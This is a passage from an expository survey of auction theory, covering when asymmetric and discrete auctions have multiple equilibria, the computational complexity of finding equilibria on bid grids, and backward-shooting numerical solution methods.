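Bidder 1 can easily avoid dominated bids without changing the outcome by bidding a little less than their value when it is below 3, as long as bidder 2 still does not want to bid less than 3. When bidder 2's value is 6, bidding 3 earns 1.8, so a lower bid b must win with probability at most 1.8/(6 − b). Bidder 1 with a value v below 3 can therefore bid anything from 6 − 9/v (or zero, if that is negative) up to v. For example, with a value of 2, they can bid anything from 1.5 to 2.

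This repair doesn't work for the other outcomes. If the lowest winning bid m is between 3 and 5, bidder 2 with a value of 6 earns m(6 − m)/5, which is less than 1.8. If m is above 5, they earn 6 − m, which is less than 1. But if bidder 1 never overbids, bidder 2 can earn at least 1.8 by bidding 3. The outcomes with higher prices therefore all depend on overbidding, so excluding dominated bids leaves only the outcome of the first equilibrium.

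Kaplan and Zamir reply that people do use weakly dominated strategies, citing a large experimental literature and a 1999 discussion by Ken Binmore. Most of the direct evidence on overbidding comes from second-price auctions, where no bid does better than bidding one's value. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, report that repeated experiments with this format find more overbidding than underbidding. Kagel and Levin found in 1993 that many participants bid above their value. According to *When a risky prospect is valued more than its best possible outcome*, Kagel and Levin suggested that the best strategy may not be obvious to participants, or that the auction gives them too little feedback to learn it.

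The evidence does not apply directly to first-price auctions. In a second-price auction, a bidder can win with a bid above their value and still profit, because the price is the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, winning with such a bid always means a loss, so the mistake is much easier to see. The feedback explanation still fits Kaplan and Zamir's example, because bidder 1's overbids never win and so bidder 1 never has a loss to learn from.

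The extra equilibria also require more than overbidding by some people. Bidder 1's losing bids have to be close enough to m across a wide range of values, and bidder 2 has to expect this and bid accordingly. The experiments on second-price auctions do not show that bidders would coordinate this way, but they do weaken the case for assuming that nobody ever overbids, especially if a bidder with poor chances has faced the same strong rival many times and has never lost money by overbidding.

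Kaplan and Zamir conclude that researchers should be more careful about assuming no overbidding in asymmetric auctions, though they do not argue that the standard equilibrium is wrong. In their main example, a seller who relies on this assumption would predict revenue of 3.99, while the other equilibria give revenue ranging from just above 3.99 to almost 6.

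## Auction formats in which several equilibria are common

The overbids in Kaplan and Zamir's example never win, because the winner of a first-price auction pays their own bid. Under other payment rules, an overbidder can win at a profit, and an auction can then have infinitely many equilibria even if all bidders' values have the same distribution.

### Second-price auctions

Levin (2004) proves in *Auction Theory* that no bid in a second-price auction ever does better than bidding one's value, because a bidder's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Everyone bidding their value is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the distributions of values.

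Second-price auctions also have equilibria in which bidders don't bid their values. *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information* (Wang and Tang, 2018) mentions one for values in [0,1], in which one bidder always bids 1 and the rest bid 0. The high bidder wins and pays nothing, so they cannot do better. Anyone else would have to pay 1 to win, and the item is never worth more than that to them. With two bidders and uniform values, the seller earns nothing in this equilibrium, compared with 1/3 on average when both bid their values. The winner's average value also falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because the same bidder wins every time.

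*All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) identifies every equilibrium for three or more bidders with independent private values. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to several identical items and gives formulas that are simple when there is only one item. The bidders' value distributions may differ but must have the same support, which we can take to be [0,1].

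For any bidder and any threshold t between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which that bidder bids t when their value is below t, and each other bidder bids 0 when their own value is below t. Any bidder whose value is at least t bids that value. The only other equilibria are the one in which everyone bids their value and those in which one bidder always bids at least 1 and the rest bid 0.

Suppose t is 0.5 and the three bidders' values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The first bidder bids 0.5, wins and pays nothing. The second bidder values the item more, but would have to pay 0.5 to get it. The first bidder would not gain by bidding 0.2 instead, because the rivals never bid between 0 and 0.5. With three uniform values, the seller's expected revenue is 0.469 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.5 when everyone bids their value.

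These threshold equilibria do not depend on the distributions of values, so no condition on them, such as log-concavity, could exclude these equilibria. No bidder would want to change their bid after learning all the values, so the results of past auctions would give bidders no reason to bid differently.

With only two bidders there are even more equilibria. For example, each bidder could bid their value unless it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, in which case bidder 1 bids 0.6 and bidder 2 bids 0.4. Neither loses anything by skipping this gap, because the other never bids strictly inside it. An equilibrium can have any number of such gaps.

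This equilibrium would fail with a third bidder. A third bidder with a value of 0.5 would want to bid more than 0.4, in case bidder 1's value is low and bidder 2 bids 0.4. That bid would fall inside the gap, so bidder 1 would sometimes pay more than the item is worth to them by bidding 0.6. The threshold equilibria avoid this problem because their gap starts at zero. The chosen bidder never bids less than t, so a third bidder with a value below t cannot win at a profit.

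With three or more bidders, any minimum bid above some possible values leaves only the equilibrium in which bidders bid their value if it reaches the minimum and otherwise stay out. Suppose the minimum bid is 0.1 in the example with a threshold of 0.5. If the first bidder's value is 0.05, they would now lose money by bidding 0.5 when everyone else stayed out, because they would pay 0.1. They therefore stay out, which gives the others a chance to win at 0.1. The others then start bidding at values between 0.1 and 0.5, and these bids in turn make overbidding unprofitable. Blume and colleagues call this process contagion. It does not work with two bidders, where the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 remains under a minimum bid of 0.1.

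Excluding weakly dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium for any number of bidders. With three or more bidders, ruling out overbidding is enough, because in every other equilibrium one bidder overbids.

Levin notes that, with independent private values, an ascending auction in which the price rises continuously and bidders drop out has the same equilibria as the second-price auction. Only the equilibrium in which each bidder drops out at their value is a sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that also requires sensible behaviour in situations that never arise in equilibrium.

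### When the item has a common value

Some items, such as oil fields, are worth about the same to every bidder, but bidders have different information about that value. Maskin and Riley credit Paul Milgrom with first noting, in 1981, that a two-bidder ascending auction of an item with a pure common value always has a continuum of equilibria. Such an auction ends as soon as one bidder drops out, so it works like a second-price auction.

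Suppose the item is worth s₁ + s₂ to both bidders. Bidder 1 sees only s₁ and bidder 2 only s₂, and both signals are uniform on [0,1]. For every positive number k, there is an equilibrium in which bidder 1 drops out at a price of (1 + k)s₁ and bidder 2 at (1 + 1/k)s₂.

To check this, suppose bidder 2 drops out at price p. Bidder 2's signal must then be pk/(1 + k), so the item is worth s₁ + pk/(1 + k). This exceeds p exactly when p is below (1 + k)s₁, the price at which bidder 1 plans to drop out. The same calculation works for bidder 2.

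When k is 1, both bidders use the same strategy, and each expects to earn 0.167. When k is 4, bidder 1 stays in until the price reaches 5s₁, and bidder 2 stays in only until it reaches 1.25s₂. Bidder 1 then wins 87.5% of the time and expects to earn 0.385, while bidder 2 expects to earn 0.042. Expected revenue falls from 0.667 to 0.573.

Bidder 2 is right to be cautious. If bidder 1 drops out at a price of 1 when k is 4, bidder 1's signal is 0.2, so bidder 2 needs a signal above 0.8 to want the item at that price. When k is 1, the same exit implies that bidder 1's signal is 0.5, so bidder 2 needs a signal above 0.5.

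Excluding dominated bids does not make the equilibrium unique. Bidder 1's plan with k = 4 includes some dominated bids, since with a signal of 0.5 they would stay in up to 2.5 for an item worth at most 1.5. But bidder 2 never stays in beyond 1.25, so whenever s₁ is above 0.25, bidder 1 can instead stay in until the price reaches s₁ + 1 without changing the outcome. No bid in this modified equilibrium is dominated.

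There are so many equilibria because both bidders have the same equilibrium condition. If they drop out at p when their signals are s₁ and s₂, that condition is s₁ + s₂ = p, which is one equation for two unknown functions.

In a first-price auction of the same item, there are two different equations. Writing s₁(b) and s₂(b) for the signals behind a bid of b, the first-order conditions are

(s₁ + s₂ − b)s₂′ = s₂ and (s₁ + s₂ − b)s₁′ = s₁.

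Dividing one equation by the other shows that s₁/s₂ is constant. As with private values, both bidders must have the same highest bid, so the ratio is 1, and the equations then imply that each bidder bids their own signal. In the ascending auction, bidder 1 can plan to bid far above bidder 2's highest bid without paying more, so the ratio is not determined.

The problem also arises with more than two bidders. In *Equilibria in open common value auctions*, Bikhchandani and Riley (1991) prove that ascending auctions have a continuum of equilibria when bidders cannot return after dropping out. This could happen because, once all but two bidders have left, the last two are in much the same position as in the two-bidder auction. The paper also gives a sufficient condition for a sealed second-price auction to have only one equilibrium. For two bidders, it gives plausible conditions under which the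 symmetric equilibrium brings in the most revenue, as in the example.

When an auction has several equilibria, theorists often assume that bidders play a symmetric one. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Auctions with Contract Design* when they calculate how much an advertising platform should reward the winning advertiser for quality. If bidders have different distributions, a symmetric equilibrium may not exist.

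### The war of attrition and the all-pay auction

In a war of attrition, two rivals hold out for a prize until one gives up. Both pay for the time they spend, so each pays the loser's bid. Biologists use the model to study animal contests, and economists use it to study firms in a shrinking market.

To explain why a bidder might want a reputation for aggression, Maskin and Riley cite a 1980 example by Riley with a continuum of equilibria. In these equilibria, one bidder is aggressive and the other passive, and the aggressive bidder gains more by being more aggressive. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, showed that such a continuum generally exists when the rivals' values are private information.

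Let both values be uniform on [0,1], and let k(v) be the value at which bidder 2 holds out exactly as long as bidder 1 does with a value of v. Each bidder gives up when the cost of waiting a moment longer equals the value of the prize times the chance that the rival gives up in that moment. Combining the two conditions gives

k′ = k(1 − k) / (v(1 − v)),

and the solutions are

k/(1 − k) = A · v/(1 − v)

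for any positive number A. They all satisfy k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1, so the boundary conditions do not help to choose between them. When A is 1, the bidders behave alike and each expects to earn 0.167. When A is 4, bidder 1 with a value of 0.5 holds out as long as bidder 2 with a value of 0.8. Bidder 1 then expects to earn 0.290 and bidder 2 only 0.072.

The aggressive bidder has no reason to behave differently, since the rival's early exits make holding out worthwhile. A reputation for bidding a certain way can also be profitable in a first-price auction, but the bidder then has an incentive to depart from it. In an example by Wang and Tang, two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and one publicly commits to bidding v²/2, where v is their own value. The other's best response is to bid a third of their value. The committed bidder earns 0.203 on average, compared with 0.167 in equilibrium.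 But with a value of 1 they have to bid 0.5 when 1/3 would always win, so they would like to break their commitment.

If the winner also has to pay their own bid, as in the all-pay auction, a standard model of lobbying and patent races, the multiplicity disappears. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, prove that this auction has exactly one equilibrium with two risk-neutral bidders, even if their value distributions differ. They assume that values are private and independent, with the same support, [0,1], and no mass point at zero, and that the densities are positive and continuously differentiable between the endpoints.

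The theorem does not need the no-overbidding rule. Anyone who bids above their value in an all-pay auction loses money whether they win or not, so they would do better to bid zero.

The proof again uses the function k that matches the two bidders' values. The first-order conditions give

k′(v) = k(v)F₁′(v) / (v F₂′(k(v))).

The bidders' highest bids must be equal, so k(1) = 1, and only one solution passes through this point. Bidder 1's bid at value v is then the integral of kF₁′ over the lower values at which bidder 1 bids more than zero.

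In an example from the paper, F₁(v) = v⁵ and F₂(v) = v², so bidder 1 tends to have the higher value. The equation becomes k′ = (5/2)v³, and its solution is

k(v) = (5v⁴ + 3)/8.

Since k(0) is 3/8, bidder 2 bids zero whenever their value is below 3/8, which happens with probability 9/64, about 14%. The first-price theorems need extra conditions at the lower end because the top bid is unknown in a first-price auction and has to be consistent with what happens there. In the all-pay auction, we can find k without knowing any bids and then compute the bids upward from zero, which also gives the top bid.

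Amann and Leininger also connect the two formats. Suppose the loser pays their own bid and the winner pays a weighted average, with weight λ on the loser's bid and 1 − λ on their own. The all-pay auction has λ = 0 and the war of attrition has λ = 1. For uniform values, the matching function satisfies

k/(1 − λk) = A · v/(1 − λv).

If λ is below 1, setting v and k to 1 gives A = 1, so the equilibrium is unique. If λ is 1, both sides are infinite at that point and A can take any value. The paper also proves uniqueness for every λ below 1 when the distributions are asymmetric, under essentially the same conditions.

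This suggests choosing among the equilibria of the war of attrition by taking the limit of the unique equilibria as λ approaches 1. With identical distributions, the limit is the symmetric equilibrium. Amann and Leininger defend the method as realistic because the winner is still fully engaged when the loser gives up, and so always spends slightly more than the loser. The method also works when bidders have different distributions and symmetry cannot be used to select an equilibrium.

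### First-price auctions without limits on bids or values

First-price auctions can also have several equilibria. Kaplan and Zamir point out that even the uniqueness result for symmetric auctions needs a lower bound on bids, citing Baye and Morgan (1999) and Kaplan and Wettstein (2000).

Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1, and both know this. If bids cannot be negative, both bid 1 and earn nothing. If bidders may submit negative bids of any size, asking the seller to pay them to take the item, there is a mixed equilibrium for every expected profit c between 0 and 1/2, and for larger c too if the seller must accept an average loss. Each bidder draws a random bid from the range below 1 − c, with probability c/(1 − b) of bidding b or less. A bid of b wins with that probability and earns 1 − b when it does, so every bid in the range earns c on average. A bid above 1 − c always wins but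 earns less than c.

However low the bid, the profit from winning is large enough to make up for the small chance of winning. A lower bound on bids limits this profit, so a bid with almost no chance of winning could not earn c.

Private values do not remove the problem. If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and bids have no lower bound, bidding

b(v) = v/2 − K/v

is an equilibrium for every K ≥ 0. The usual solution, v/2, has K = 0. A positive K raises each bidder's expected payoff by K at every positive value and lowers the seller's revenue from 1/3 to 1/3 − 2K. With K = 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.1 bids −0.95.

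A seller can rule out all these equilibria by refusing negative bids, as most sellers do. In procurement, where the lowest price wins, the equivalent rule is a maximum price. Assuming such a limit matters more there, because a buyer who has to purchase at any price has no maximum.

Maskin and Riley's conjecture concerns auctions with unbounded values, where their uniqueness proof has no top bid to start from. In the war of attrition, the lack of a finite top bid can lead to a continuum of equilibria, because the condition at the top bid does not select a solution. But the first-price auction has different equations, and Maskin and Riley do not prove their conjecture.

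The question does not arise when supports are bounded, so a researcher who has fitted a distribution with an unlimited upper tail, such as the lognormal, can truncate it at a high value before solving for the equilibrium. If the conjecture is right, the computed equilibrium might depend on where each bidder's distribution is truncated, so it would be worth trying several cutoffs.

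## What changes when bids are restricted to a grid, and how hard the search becomes

The uniqueness theorems for first-price auctions, and most of the existence theorems, assume bidders can bid any amount. Most algorithms allow only a finite list of bids, called a grid, and many also replace each bidder's value distribution with a finite list of values. The resulting auction may have more equilibria than the original, or none in pure strategies.

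If values stay continuous, Athey's theorem still provides a pure, monotone equilibrium on every finite grid. If each bidder has only finitely many possible values, Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium, but bidders may have to randomise. Nash's theorem applies because we can treat each bidder at each value as a separate player, so two bidders with ten possible values each become twenty players. Either case can have more than one equilibrium.

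### One auction on several grids

Suppose each of two bidders has a value of 0 with probability 6% and 2.25 with probability 94%. Neither bids above their value, and a coin toss breaks ties. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) uses these numbers in a proof described below. A bidder with a value of 0 bids 0, so we only need to find the bid at a value of 2.25.

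If bids must be whole numbers and the rival bids 1 at the high value, a bid of 1 wins 53% of the time and earns 1.25 × 0.53, or about 0.66. A bid of 2 always wins but earns only 0.25, and a bid of 0 earns 0.07, so the best response is also to bid 1.

If the rival bids 2, matching that bid earns 0.25 × 0.53, or about 0.13. A bid of 1 now wins only against a rival with a value of 0 and earns 0.075, and a bid of 0 again earns 0.07. The best response is therefore to bid 2. There are thus two equilibria, one in which both bidders bid 1 and one in which both bid 2, and the seller earns twice as much in the second.

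Nobody overbids here, whereas the extra equilibria in Kaplan and Zamir's example needed overbidding. The bidders also don't need to be identical, since both equilibria remain if one bidder has a value of 0 with probability 10% instead of 6%. They also remain if we make the values continuous by spreading the low value evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the high value evenly between 2.2 and 2.3.

Making the grid finer changes the answer again:

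| Gap between bids | Pure equilibria (bid at a value of 2.25) | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.00 or 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 or 2 | 1.49 or 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 or 2 | 1.74 or 1.99 |
| 0.1 | None | |
| Any bid allowed | None, only a mixed equilibrium | 1.99 |

When the allowed bids are 0.1 apart, two bidders who make the same bid below 2.1 would each gain by bidding 0.1 more. If both bid 2.1, a bidder earns 0.08 by staying there and 0.05 by bidding higher, but 0.13 by dropping to 0.1 and beating the rival in the rare case that the rival's value is 0. If the two bids differ, the lower bidder does best to drop to 0.1, and the higher bidder then does best to drop to 0.2. The lower bidder would then rather bid 0.3.

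Even an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with two identical bidders who bid in multiples of 1/12. Each bidder's value is 0 with probability 76.3% and 1 otherwise. If a rival with value 1 bids 1/12, the best response for a bidder with value 1 is 2/12. The best response to 2/12 is 3/12, and the best response to 3/12 is 1/12 again. Whatever pure strategies the two bidders choose, at least one could gain 1/72 or more by switching.

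A mixed equilibrium does exist. At the high value, each bidder bids 1/12 about 19% of the time, 2/12 about 47% of the time and 3/12 about 34% of the time, and each of these bids gives an expected payoff of 0.72. If we spread the value of 1 over a tiny interval just below 1, the bidders can do nearly the same thing without randomising: the lowest 19% of these values bid 1/12, the next 47% bid 2/12 and the rest bid 3/12. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues generalise this into a conversion between approximate mixed equilibria with discrete values and approximate pure equilibria with continuous values. A program that looks only for pure strategies is therefore safer with continuous values than with a finite list of values.

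### How far grid equilibria are from the continuous one

*The importance of being discrete* (Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon, 2020) studies auctions in which values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum, every value is equally likely, and bidders avoid weakly dominated bids. The bidders are identical, so the results can be compared with known formulas.

With two bidders, each bids half their value in the continuous equilibrium. If tied bidders both lose, the discrete auction has exactly two symmetric pure equilibria. In one, bidders round half their value down to a whole number, and in the other they round it up. Both approach the continuous equilibrium as the bid steps shrink relative to the values.

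If a coin toss breaks ties, bidding half one's value, rounded down, is still an equilibrium when the maximum value is odd. When the maximum is even and at least 10, there is no symmetric pure equilibrium. For example, suppose the maximum is 10 and the rival bids half their value, rounded down. A bidder with a value of 10 who bids 5 beats ten of the rival's eleven possible values and ties with the other, for an average payoff of 5 × 10.5/11, or 4.77. Bidding 4 beats eight values and ties with two, for a higher average payoff of 6 × 9/11, or 4.91.

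However, for any even maximum, a bidder can gain less than a quarter of one bid step by abandoning the rounding-down rule. The rule is therefore still an approximate equilibrium, and a researcher who needs a prediction to the nearest cent would lose little by using it.

With three bidders, no symmetric pure equilibrium exists if a value of 4 is possible and tied bidders again lose. In such an equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 2 would have to bid 1, and a bidder with a value of 3 would have to bid 2. A bidder with a value of 4 would then have to bid 2 or 3. If the strategy is to bid 2, this bidder wins when both rivals have values of at most 2. With S possible values, they earn 2 × (3/S)², or 18/S², but a bid of 3 would earn at least 25/S². If the strategy is to bid 3, they earn 16/S², but a bid of 2 would earn 18/S². With 1,000 possible values, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon's result rules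 out a symmetric pure equilibrium for any number of bidders from 3 to 692.

They also searched small auctions by computer for pure equilibria in which identical bidders behave differently. With ten possible values and ten possible bids, each bidder has ten billion bid functions, so they first had to discard the dominated ones. In some three-bidder auctions, they found asymmetric equilibria very close to the continuous formula. When ties were broken by coin toss, they found two-bidder and three-bidder auctions with no pure equilibrium of any kind.

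The all-pay auction departs further from its continuous version. On these grids, it has no symmetric pure equilibrium once the maximum value is at least 10, for any number of bidders and under either tie-breaking rule. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon cite a 2006 experiment with six bidders and 1,000 possible values, whose designers assumed that such a fine grid would preserve the continuous equilibrium.

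Some grids do preserve the equilibrium. For example, with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, each bidder bids exactly half their value in equilibrium if values are even numbers, bids are whole numbers, and tied bidders lose. But adding a single bid between two of the permitted ones destroys this equilibrium. The construction also starts from a known symmetric solution, so it is more useful for designing experiments than for solving an asymmetric auction.

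If a uniqueness theorem shows that an asymmetric auction with continuous values has only one equilibrium when bids are continuous, Athey's convergence argument implies that all grid equilibria without overbidding approach it as the grid becomes finer, at least for bids that can win. If two grid equilibria of this kind are very different, the grid is too coarse. The argument does not establish how fine the grid has to be, so the practical test is to halve the bid steps and solve again.

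With discrete values, it makes more sense to expect a set of mixed strategies than a single bid function. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) make this point about learning algorithms in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*.

### Discrete values with unrestricted bids

An algorithm can also keep the finite list of values and allow any bid. Wang, Shen and Zuo study this case in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions*. They prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique for any number of asymmetric bidders with independent values, provided that nobody overbids and a second-price auction breaks ties. Unlike Lebrun's proof, theirs needs no condition such as log-concavity. Each bidder's lowest value has positive probability, which also removes the difficulty at the lower end in Maskin and Riley's proof. Bidders usually randomise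 in this equilibrium, as in the earlier auction with values of 0 and 1.

Wang, Shen and Zuo's proof doubles as an algorithm, which guesses the top bid and works downwards. We can follow it in the auction from Ceesay and colleagues, where bidder 1 has a value of 1 with probability 3/4, bidder 2 has a value of 1 with probability 1/2, and both otherwise have a value of 0. The lowest winning bid is 0. Let t be the top bid, which always wins and earns 1 − t. Every other bid that a bidder with a value of 1 might make must earn the same, so the probability that the rival bids b or less is

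(1 − t)/(1 − b).

Suppose we guess that t is 0.6. As we move down from the top bid, this probability falls to 1/2 at a bid of 0.2. Bidder 2 therefore never bids below 0.2 when its value is 1, so bidder 1 has no competition there. But bids should continue down to 0, so the guess was too high.

A guess of 0.4 is too low, because the probability is still 0.6 at a bid of 0. Both bidders would then sometimes bid 0 with a value of 1, and either would gain by bidding slightly more.

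With t = 0.5, bidder 2's probability runs out exactly at 0. Bidder 1 has 1/4 left over, so they bid 0 a third of the time when their value is 1, as in Ceesay and colleagues' solution. The second-price tie-break lets bidder 1 win these ties against a rival with a value of 0. Under random tie-breaking, bidder 1 would gain by bidding slightly more than 0, so this would not be an equilibrium. Wang, Shen and Zuo say that their algorithm still gives an approximate equilibrium without the second-price tie-break.

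With more bidders and values, the algorithm tracks which bidders are competing at each bid. Between the points where this group or its values change, the bid distributions have a formula, so the program never has to solve a differential equation numerically. In the paper's experiments, this was faster and more accurate than approximating the discrete distributions with continuous ones.

In equilibrium, the range of a bidder's bids can have gaps. In one example with four bidders, bidder 3 bids between 2 and 6 when its value is 9, and between 8 and 9 when its value is 20. The other bidders compete between 6 and 8, where bidder 3 never bids. A program that assumed each bidder's bids filled a single interval would miss this equilibrium.

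### Finding an answer and deciding whether there is one

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time to solve it grows with the size of the input. For an auction, the input is the bidders, their distributions and the permitted bids. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

An auction may have no pure equilibrium, so one problem is to decide whether a given auction has one. When values and bids are discrete, a proposed equilibrium is easy to verify. A program can calculate what each bidder would earn from every permitted bid, given the others' strategies, and check that no bidder would gain by switching. Listing every possible tie would take too long with many bidders, but Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues avoid this by adding bidders one at a time and recording only how many have made the highest bid.

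NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proof of a yes answer. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

Even when an equilibrium is certain to exist, finding one may be difficult. The class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, covers many searches of this kind. They can be pictured as a search through a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. A solution must exist because the given path has to end somewhere, but that path may be too long to follow in practice. A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it into such a search, and PPAD-complete if it is also as hard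 as any other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete.

### The results so far

The results in this part all concern auctions with a finite list of bids. An early conference paper, *Existence and computation of equilibria of first-price auctions with integral valuations* (2009), showed that deciding whether a symmetric pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard in its most general setting, with whole-number values and bids. It also gave algorithms for independent values under random and second-price tie-breaking.

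*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas and co-authors, final version 2023) began a more systematic study. In its model, values are continuous and ties are broken at random, so a pure equilibrium always exists. Beliefs are subjective, so two bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. Under these assumptions, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. FIXP is a class of problems whose exact solutions may involve irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write down in full.

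Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, remove the subjective beliefs by assuming that everyone knows the true distributions of values, which are independent and continuous. They prove PPAD-completeness even with only three permitted bids, but the seller has to use an unusual tie-breaking rule that assigns a separate winning probability to each bidder in every possible tie of two or three. The proof uses these probabilities to make the bidders affect one another in different ways. The required accuracy also increases with the number of bidders.

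When ties are broken at random, the same paper gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is efficient for any fixed tolerance ε, although its running time may rise very steeply as ε shrinks. With n bidders, the running time is proportional to n⁴ times a function of 1/ε and does not depend on the number of permitted bids.

The number of bids doesn't matter because a coarser grid does limited harm. Suppose a bidder in an equilibrium on a coarse grid considers a bid between two grid points. By rounding up to the next grid point, the bidder would win at least as often and pay at most one grid step more. The bidder therefore cannot gain more than one step by leaving the grid. In the example with values of 0 and 2.25, the bidders are in equilibrium in whole numbers when both bid 1. If the seller allowed any bid, a bidder could gain about 0.59 by bidding just above 1, which is large but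 still less than one step.

In 2024, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues returned to subjective beliefs, now with discrete values and ties broken at random. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if the equilibrium may leave bidders a small gain from changing their bids. A mixed equilibrium always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

The NP-completeness proof builds a logic circuit out of bidders, using the two effects of the grid described earlier. A pair of bidders with values of 0 and 2.25 has two equilibria, so their bids can represent true or false. Other bidders' best responses act as logic gates. Each of these bidders believes that all but one or two specific rivals have a value of 0, so the gates don't interfere with one another. The last two bidders have no pure equilibrium between them unless the circuit's output is true. The auction therefore has a pure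 equilibrium exactly when some combination of inputs makes the output true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

A 2025 paper by the same group, *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, replaces subjective beliefs with one joint distribution that everyone knows. Values are discrete and may be correlated in any way, and ties are broken at random. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still NP-hard. A bidder may now belong to two gates. The proof therefore arranges the gates in layers and makes each layer much less likely to matter than the one before, so that a bidder responds almost entirely to the gate that is supposed to control them. The paper also proves that a monotone mixed equilibrium exists if the values are affiliated.

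In October 2026, Chen and colleagues settled an open question by proving that finding a mixed equilibrium with correlated values is PPAD-complete. Their result assumes discrete values, random tie-breaking and no overbidding, and it holds even when the only permitted bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5. It also holds for approximate equilibria with some fixed tolerance, so there is no approximation scheme like Chen and Peng's for correlated values in general unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm.

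The proof first considers a simpler game in which bidders have known values and at most four randomly chosen bidders take part in each auction. The main obstacle is that two bidders in the same auction influence each other, but a gate should pass information in only one direction. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a second bidder who copies the first, and by making the auctions that enforce the copying much more frequent than the others.

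They name independent private values as the most important open case. In this case, the standard asymmetric auction on a grid, everyone knows the true distributions, which may differ between bidders, and ties are broken at random. Any difficulty has to come from the asymmetry, because Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, give an efficient algorithm for continuous values when all bidders share one distribution. The algorithm guesses the payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value, works down to find the values at which bidders switch from one bid to the next, and adjusts the guess until the last switching point equals the lowest possible value. With asymmetric bidders, a single guess no longer determines everyone's strategy.

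| Beliefs and values | Ties | What is known on a bid grid |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective beliefs, independent continuous values | Random | A pure equilibrium exists; finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete |
| Subjective beliefs, independent discrete values | Random | Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete; finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete |
| Common beliefs, correlated discrete values | Random | Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard; finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete |
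| Common beliefs, independent continuous values | Special rule for ties of two or three | Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete |
| Common beliefs, independent continuous values, different distributions | Random | Approximation scheme for a fixed tolerance; general difficulty open |
| Common beliefs, independent continuous values, identical distributions | Random | Efficient algorithm |

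### What this means for an auction with two bidders

The hardness proofs build circuits out of bidders, so the number of bidders grows with the circuit and the proofs do not apply to auctions with only two bidders. They are also worst-case results, which imply that no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every auction of a certain type, but a particular auction may still be easy to solve.

Algorithms also exist for auctions with a fixed number of bidders. The 2023 paper on subjective beliefs includes an efficient one for when the number of possible bids is fixed too. The 2025 paper has approximation algorithms for affiliated values, which include independent ones. These algorithms use monotone bidding. Having only two players is not enough by itself, because finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete.

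"Efficient" in this sense does not always mean fast. Some of these algorithms solve systems of polynomial inequalities, and their running time grows exponentially with the number of bids. They would be far too slow on a grid of a hundred bids unless the grid were first made coarser.

Chen and Peng's scheme limits only the average (ex ante) utility loss. They show how to convert an average loss of ε into a loss of at most (2n + 10)√ε at every value. With two bidders and a highest value of 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 at every value this way would require an average loss of about 0.0000005.

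If the search for an equilibrium fails in a two-bidder auction with independent values, PPAD-hardness is therefore a poor explanation. It makes more sense to first check whether the program is looking for a pure-strategy equilibrium with discrete values and bids on a grid, since one may not exist.

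## Solving the equilibrium equations numerically

A solver can avoid a bid grid by working directly with the first-order conditions, which assume continuous values and unrestricted bids. These conditions are differential equations, which standard software solves easily from a known starting point, but neither end of the bid range provides one. At the bottom, infinitely many solutions can start from the same point if bidders share a lowest value. At the top, we know the bidders' values but not the highest bid.

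### Guessing the top bid

The classical method, backward shooting, starts at the top. For two bidders, or more who share the same highest value, it works as follows:

1. Guess the top bid, and give every bidder their highest value at that bid.
2. Integrate the first-order conditions downwards in small steps.
3. Check whether the solution meets the lower boundary condition.
4. If it doesn't, adjust the guess and run the program again.

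We can search for the top bid in the earlier example, with values uniform on [0, 1/2] and [0, 1], as if we didn't know it is 1/3. It must lie between 0 and 1/2, so we first try the midpoint, 0.25. Both bidders still have positive values when the bid reaches zero, so this guess is too low. With a guess of 0.375, a bidder's profit margin vanishes at a bid of 0.25 and the run breaks down, so this guess is too high. The next guess, 0.3125, is too low, and 0.34375 is too high, with a breakdown at 0.125. Each run halves the remaining interval, and after twenty runs it is less than a millionth wide.

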